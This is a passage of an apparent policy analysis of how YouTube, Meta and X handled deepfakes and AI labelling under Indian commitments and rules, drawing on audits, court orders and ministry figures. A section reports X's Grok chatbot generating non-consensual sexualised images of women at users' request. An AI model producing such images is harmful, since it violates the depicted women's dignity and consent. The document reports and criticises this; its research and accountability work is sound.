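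Meta has separate rules for advertisements. It labels ad images made or significantly edited with its own or other companies' AI tools, and it requires advertisers to disclose AI-made images, video or audio in ads about politics, elections or social issues.

On 2 December 2026 Meta made its strictest change so far. Facebook and Instagram users must now label realistic AI-made images as well as video and audio, and Meta will limit the reach of content that breaks the rule (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). It will also stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break it. Creators can restore a post's eligibility by adding the label or asking for a review, and Instagram admitted that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Unlike YouTube's labels, this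 policy directly addresses spread (undertaking 3), but only where Meta detects that a label is missing, and it is too recent to have a track record.

### X

X did the least. Its 2023 policy already allowed it to remove misleading media likely to cause serious harm and to label or restrict less dangerous cases. But the policy also allows the company to do nothing when it cannot reliably tell whether someone has altered a video. Weatherbed reported in February 2026, nine days before India's labelling rules took effect, that X still had no system for labelling AI-made content.

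The next month, X added a setting that lets users mark new or existing posts "Made with AI", described in Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026). Users choose whether to apply the label, so a post without it may still be AI-made, as Roboin's *What does "Made with AI" on X posts mean* (2026) points out. X made disclosure compulsory only for paid creators who post AI-made videos of armed conflict, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. It planned to find violations through metadata and Community Notes, its system of user-written corrections. X also watermarks images and videos from its chatbot, Grok.

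An optional label is a small step on undertaking 7. It came more than two years after the meetings, and X may not have attended the second one. X does not appear to have announced a new way for Indian victims of deepfakes to report them.

### What Meta and X told the ministry's committee

MeitY's deepfake committee heard from platforms in January 2025. ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* summarises the ministry's account of that meeting. Meta told the committee that sophisticated actors could easily remove watermarks and labels, and that society could not depend on a single actor to solve the problem. It said that its AI-labelling policy also covered advertisements and that it was working to protect celebrities' likenesses.

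Meta was right about watermarks and labels. But its own labelling relied largely on uploaders' declarations and on signals in the file, so Meta was also admitting that its labels would miss a determined faker. That makes it harder for Meta to present labels as an adequate answer to deepfakes. Its argument is still consistent with Vaishnaw's report in 2023 that all the platforms considered detection possible, because detection can in principle work on a file with no watermark.

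According to the ministry's record, X told the committee that it takes down deceptive content under its synthetic media policy and works within existing law. This overstates the policy, which reserves removal for cases of serious harm.

### What changed for the February 2026 rules

The disclosure tools on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram predate MeitY's draft labelling rules, although The Mainstream's *Social media platforms introduce AI content labelling tools* (2025) presented them as a response to the draft. When the article appeared in November 2025, soon after the draft was published, YouTube's tool was already 20 months old and Meta's labels dated from May 2024. An official quoted in the article complained that platforms asked users to label only realistic content. The final rules also concern realistic content, so that objection largely ceased to apply. Meta's exemption for images remained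 a problem, because the Indian rules cover images too.

None of the three companies seems to have announced a labelling feature for India alone when the rules took effect. Reports conflict on how much time they had to comply. Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026) reported that the government would let platforms add the technology before it enforced the rules strictly, while ThePrint reported that MeitY was not considering an extension. In April, officials called compliance with labelling unsatisfactory and proposed that YouTube, Instagram and X display labels continuously, according to Vision IAS's *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over 'unsatisfactory compliance'* (2026).

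YouTube introduced more visible labels in May, and Meta began requiring labels on images in December. X's optional setting appears to fall short of the duty to ask users for a declaration and check it. The companies may have added steps for Indian uploaders without publicising them, but their general policies do not show that they were ready in February.

### The monthly compliance reports

The monthly reports that the IT Rules require from large social media platforms cannot show whether removals of deepfakes rose after November 2023, or how many complaints from impersonated people the platforms resolved within 24 hours. Under Rule 4(1)(d), a platform must give details of the complaints it received and what it did about them, and the number of items it removed through automated monitoring. The rule does not require a separate count of deepfakes, and Google, Meta and X do not appear to publish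 one. A platform could count a fake nude of an actress under nudity and a fake investment video under fraud, without indicating that AI was involved.

### Did the undertakings cause the changes?

Most of the changes were probably not responses to the ministry. YouTube launched its disclosure tool three days after MeitY's advisory of 15 March 2024 asked for labels or metadata, but it had announced the tool in November 2023. *Indian elections 2024* (Bose, 2024) reported that Google also presented the coming labels as part of its preparations for the Indian election. Meta credited its labels to the Oversight Board.

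The helpline is the change most likely to have resulted from the Delhi meetings, because Meta built it for India and announced it less than three months after them. But in remarks published by MediaNews4U, Shivnath Thukral, Meta's policy director for India, called it consistent with the company's pledge under an industry agreement, the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. He may have preferred to credit a voluntary agreement rather than pressure from a ministry, and both could have played a part.

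The case for Indian influence is stronger in 2026, when the government had binding rules to enforce. X had gone years without a general AI label, then introduced one within weeks of the rules taking effect. Techyes' *X is working on 'Made with AI' labels* (2026) suggested that India's order might be one reason, although the war in Iran was another, at least for the rule on conflict videos. Meta's December policy closely matches Indian officials' complaints at talks in August about unlabelled videos and algorithms that kept recommending them. Meta had outlined the measures it planned at those talks, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt-Meta Talks* (2026). But it announced the policy for its platforms generally and said it was responding to users who want to know what is real.

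YouTube's labels and Meta's helpline can still count as keeping the undertakings even if the companies had already planned them. Doubts about whether the meetings caused these changes matter more for judging the ministry's method. If Google would have introduced the same labels without the Delhi meetings, the meetings achieved less than the ministers' announcements implied.

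## What outside tests, incidents and court cases show

### A test of Meta's advertising checks

In May 2024, during India's general election, two campaign groups, the corporate accountability organisation Ekō and India Civil Watch International, submitted 22 ads to Facebook that broke Meta's own rules. The ads were in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada, and each had an AI image made with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E. Meta approved 14 of them within 24 hours, according to Ekō's *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated* (2024). Several approved ads called for burning Muslims, and one called for the execution of a prominent politician.

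The groups used new Facebook accounts created outside India. They scheduled the ads for the "silence period", the 48 hours before polling when the Election Commission bans campaigning, and withdrew them all before any user could see them. Meta rejected five for hate speech or incitement. It rejected three more because they might be political, and political advertisers must first confirm their identity. Because none of the accounts had done so, Meta's identity check should have stopped most of the other ads too. The researchers also got a new version of one ad approved by changing a few words or the picture.

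Meta's written reply asked for details of the ads and described its existing policies. A spokesperson told Storyboard18 that the company checks ads before and after they go live, and that it could not comment on these ads because the authors had immediately deleted them. The deletion gave the later checks no chance to work, but it does not explain why the first check approved calls for violence.

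The test is better evidence about Meta's review of ads than about deepfakes, because most of the images showed invented scenes, such as a burning voting machine or crowds at the border, rather than real people. But Meta's disclosure rule for political ads also covers realistic images of events that never happened, and Ekō found no AI label on any approved ad. So six months after the Delhi meetings, Meta was failing to spot some AI images from well-known tools before publication. The groups wrote the ads to provoke a rejection, so 14 out of 22 is not an estimate of how often Meta misses harmful ads in general.

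### Audits of AI labels

The larger tests of labelling were not specific to India. The news outlet Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and reported in October 2025 that only 169 of them, about a third, were correctly labelled. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Meta did not dispute the findings. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok said that labelling was a work in progress, and Google did not respond.

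Indicator repeated the test a few months later with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It published the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* on 18 March 2026, four weeks after India's labelling rules took effect. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67 per cent. YouTube labelled roughly half of what it received, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

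A platform's score depended heavily on which tool had made the file. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports in its summary *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models but missed Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. Meta AI records an image's origin in a different part of the file from the Content Credentials that many other tools attach. Indicator also found that the upload device affected the result.

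These were fairly easy cases, because the files came from large companies that have promised to mark their output. The rates for malicious deepfakes could be even lower. But the audits date from October 2025 and March 2026, so they do not measure the effect of two later changes. YouTube announced automatic labelling in May 2026, and Meta tightened its policy on 2 December 2026. Neither audit included X.

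The March results are good, though indirect, evidence about India. There is no sign of a separate labelling system for Indian users, so there is no obvious reason why Instagram would detect an image in Delhi that it missed elsewhere. The Indian officials who called compliance with labelling unsatisfactory that April were probably describing the same problem.

### What the number of viral deepfakes can show

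Another way to judge platforms is to count the deepfakes that people come across. A low count, around an election for example, would reassure voters but would not show that platforms had removed anything. Perhaps few people made deepfakes, or they found that a real clip with a false caption worked as well with less effort. To credit the platforms, one would need to know how many deepfakes people had uploaded and how many of those the platforms had removed.

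WhatsApp messages are encrypted, so Meta cannot scan them for deepfakes in transit. If a study of Indian WhatsApp groups finds few AI-made videos, Meta's detection is probably not the reason. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit's helpline receives only what people find suspicious enough to forward, so its caseload can show which kinds of fake are circulating but not what share of all videos they make up.

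A platform with few AI-made images may still label them poorly. The research group AI Forensics looked for such images in TikTok and Instagram search results. Instagram had only 13 posts with AI-made images among its top results and had labelled three of them (23 per cent). TikTok had far more and had labelled about half. Thirteen posts are too few to give a reliable rate, and the study does not appear to have used Indian data.

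A video's high view count does not by itself show that a platform failed. In September 2026, an AI-made video of V. D. Satheesan, the chief minister of Kerala, dancing to a song drew millions of views (*Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced*, Open Magazine, 2026). Such a video needs a label under the February rules, but it could be lawful satire.

### Grok and the images X's own tool made

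The clearest failure on any of the three companies' services was on X, where the company's own software produced the deepfakes. Around the start of 2026, users were asking Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to make sexualised images of women who had not consented. Within days such images had "flooded" X, according to The Hitavada's *X accepts mistake, removes 600 accounts; assures compliance*.

On 2 January MeitY wrote to X's chief compliance officer for India about the company's "failure to observe statutory due diligence obligations", as quoted in The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*. It gave X 72 hours to report what it had done. The letter cited reports that people were using manipulated prompts, fake accounts and synthetic images to target women, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY issues notice to X over misuse of Grok AI* (2026). The state broadcaster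 News On AIR (2026) reported that the ministry told X that compliance with the IT Act and IT Rules was not optional. Officials warned that X could lose its safe harbour and that other platforms' AI tools could face similar action, according to The Hans India's *X blocks 3,500 posts, deletes 600 accounts*.

X first responded publicly on 4 January, when its Safety account said that the company removes illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with governments where necessary. It warned that the same applied to anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content, which put the responsibility on users. LexisNexis' *Grok obscene AI content* (2026) reports that X also asked the ministry for more time and was given until 7 January.

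X's reply to the ministry set out its strict policies on misleading posts and non-consensual sexualised images. The government found this inadequate and asked what X had removed and how it would prevent a repeat, Deccan Herald reported. On 11 January, unnamed government sources said X had accepted its mistake and promised to follow Indian law. They said it had blocked about 3,500 items, deleted more than 600 accounts and would not allow obscene imagery in future.

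Only one side has reported the admission and the figures, as with Meta's alleged admission that August. The number of removals also means little without knowing how many images Grok had made or how long they had stayed online. But nobody disputes that the images existed, and X removed a large batch of them only after a formal threat from the ministry. The episode is strong evidence that X's safeguards had failed, though it is less useful for judging how fast X handles an ordinary complaint.

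The Grok case also differs from the problem the ministers discussed in November 2023. A platform that hosts a deepfake made elsewhere has to find it among millions of uploads, possibly without metadata. X controlled Grok, so it could refuse a prompt before any image existed and keep a record of every image Grok made. The usual technical excuses for missing a deepfake therefore hardly apply.

The legal position also differs, because safe harbour covers only "third party information". One way to qualify for it also requires that the platform not select or modify what it transmits. An image that Grok draws and posts is hard to describe as someone else's information, although X could answer that a user asked for it. The ministry threatened to withdraw X's safe harbour, but it could also have argued that safe harbour never covered Grok's output.

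### What Sudhir Chaudhary had to do

Sudhir Chaudhary presents *Decode*, a news programme on India's public broadcaster. In September 2025 he learned that YouTube channels were using AI copies of his face and voice to present invented news in videos with titles such as "Trump forced to come to India". He sued, and on 10 October a Delhi High Court judge ordered the videos removed (*Mr Sudhir Chaudhary versus Meta Platforms Inc & Ors*, 2025).

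To get that order, Chaudhary had to find the videos himself. His lawyers listed 11 YouTube channels, an Instagram page and a Facebook page, with links and audience figures, then added more than 180 other YouTube links. He swore that the videos were fake and that he had authorised none of them. The judge relied on that statement and issued a temporary order without first hearing the uploaders, several of whom were unidentified.

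The order set different deadlines depending on who had posted a video:

- Uploaders with a known email address had 48 hours to remove their videos. If they did not, Google had to do it within 72 hours.
- Google had 48 hours to remove videos from the other YouTube channels.
- Meta had 48 hours to remove the Facebook and Instagram posts.

If Chaudhary found more fakes, he could ask Google or Meta to take them down within 48 hours. A company with doubts about a request had to tell him within 24 hours, and he could then go back to court. The judge also gave both companies three weeks to hand over the uploaders' subscriber details and to file sworn statements that they had complied.

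On paper, a complaint would have been faster than a lawsuit, since the limit was then 24 hours. But the order records no complaint from Chaudhary to Google or Meta before he sued, so the case cannot show that they missed the limit. The judge did not find either company at fault. The lawsuit also gave him things a complaint could not, including the uploaders' identities and a standing order against new copies. At the hearing, the companies' lawyers suggested that he could contact some of the uploaders directly, according to LatestLY's *Delhi HC protects personality rights of Sudhir Chaudhary*.

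The case is much more damaging to YouTube on detection and spread. A channel called Deep News had 364,000 subscribers and, according to Chaudhary, was posting AI-made videos of him every day. One of them had 825,000 views. Another channel used his name and had 196,000 subscribers. The list dates one YouTube video, labelled an "ai video" in its title, to August 2023. Unless that date is a typing error, the video had been online since before the Delhi meetings. Popular channels repeatedly using the same famous face were about as easy a target for detection as YouTube could expect, yet it was Chaudhary who had to find them. YouTube's likeness detection, which could have alerted him, reached Indian creators the following month.

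### Other victims who went to court

Four weeks after the Chaudhary order, the same court gave Google 36 hours to take down two YouTube channels carrying deepfakes of Rajat Sharma, the journalist who had also petitioned for regulation. It gave Google a week to provide him with the channels' contact and earnings data, according to Rediff's *Take down YouTube channels hosting deepfake videos of Rajat Sharma* (2025). Storyboard18's *Delhi High Court says users shouldn't have to approach courts over deepfakes* (2025) reports that the judges criticised platforms for acting slowly and said people should not have to go to court over such videos.

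A case brought by Slayy Point, a YouTube channel whose creators have more than ten million followers, comes closer to testing the complaints process. Their lawyer told the Delhi High Court that they had asked X to remove obscene AI-made content about one of them and that X had not acted, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court directs takedown of fake, obscene content*. If so, X missed the legal deadline for one of the most serious kinds of complaint. This is one case, and only the plaintiffs' account of it.

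The February 2026 rules have not ended these lawsuits. In July Nitin Gadkari, the roads minister, got permission to sue Meta, X and Google over deepfakes and other posts claiming that he and his family had profited from ethanol-blended fuel, according to The Pioneer's *Bombay HC permits Gadkari to sue Meta, X and others* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Directs X, Meta, Google To Take Down Defamatory AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Bombay High Court ordered the companies to remove the material on 5 August. Gadkari's case mixes impersonation with accusations about a public policy, and a platform might reasonably hesitate to remove the accusations even if it should remove the fakes at once.

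The court cases show that serious failures happened, some of them after the 2023 meetings and the 2026 rules, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The victims in these cases were two news anchors, a pair of internet celebrities and a cabinet minister, who attract more fakes than most people and can afford lawyers. Ordinary victims rarely appear in court records, even when their complaints failed. Anyone whose complaint worked had less reason to sue, so the records contain mostly failures.

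### The Gujarat case and the figures on X

The Gujarat High Court obtained a count of how one platform had responded to official notices, which is a rarer kind of evidence. Vikas Vijay Nair had asked the court to make the government regulate deepfakes. In reply, the Union home ministry argued that the law was adequate and that the main problem was patchy compliance by certain platforms, including in labelling content, detecting deepfakes and removing copies of content already flagged. The state of Gujarat complained that platforms sometimes claimed they could not find a post that was still visible at the link the police had sent.

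*Vikas Vijay Nair Versus State Of Gujarat & Others* (2026), a Gujarat High Court order of 10 April, includes the ministry's figures on a company it calls only "respondent no.7". Bisht's *Gujarat HC Sends Notices To Google, Meta, X Over Deepfake* identifies the company as X.

| Year | Notices sent to X | Links in those notices | Formal replies | Links X disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60 | 1,029 | 12 | 788 |
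| 2025 | 33 | 121 | 1 | 70 |
| 2026, to April | 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 1,160 | 13 | 864 |

X disabled roughly three-quarters of the links in the notices, though the share fell from 77 per cent in 2024 to 58 per cent in 2025. The ministry emphasised the "alarming low rate" of replies, about one for every seven notices, but disabling a link matters more to a victim than replying to a notice. The figures cover all unlawful content, with no separate count for deepfakes, and do not show how quickly X acted. The ministry said Meta and Google had become faster after connecting their systems to Sahyog, the government's portal for sending takedown notices, but the order contains no comparable figures for them.

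X may also have stayed silent partly on principle, because it was already challenging the Sahyog system in another court. Its failure to cooperate with the portal is therefore poor evidence of how it responds when a woman reports a fake nude of herself.

The Gujarat High Court issued notices to Meta, Google, X, Reddit and Scribd, told them to join Sahyog and asked for replies by 8 May. None had filed a reply by 14 August, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). X's lawyer said its reply was on its way from the United States and asked the court to change the direction to join Sahyog. Meta promised to reply within two weeks.

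In September the Supreme Court stayed the Gujarat High Court case while it considered the government's request to have the Supreme Court hear it instead (Business Standard, *SC stays Gujarat HC proceedings on PIL seeking regulation of deepfakes*, 2026). The stay halted the proceedings in which the platforms were due to answer the home ministry's claims about their compliance.
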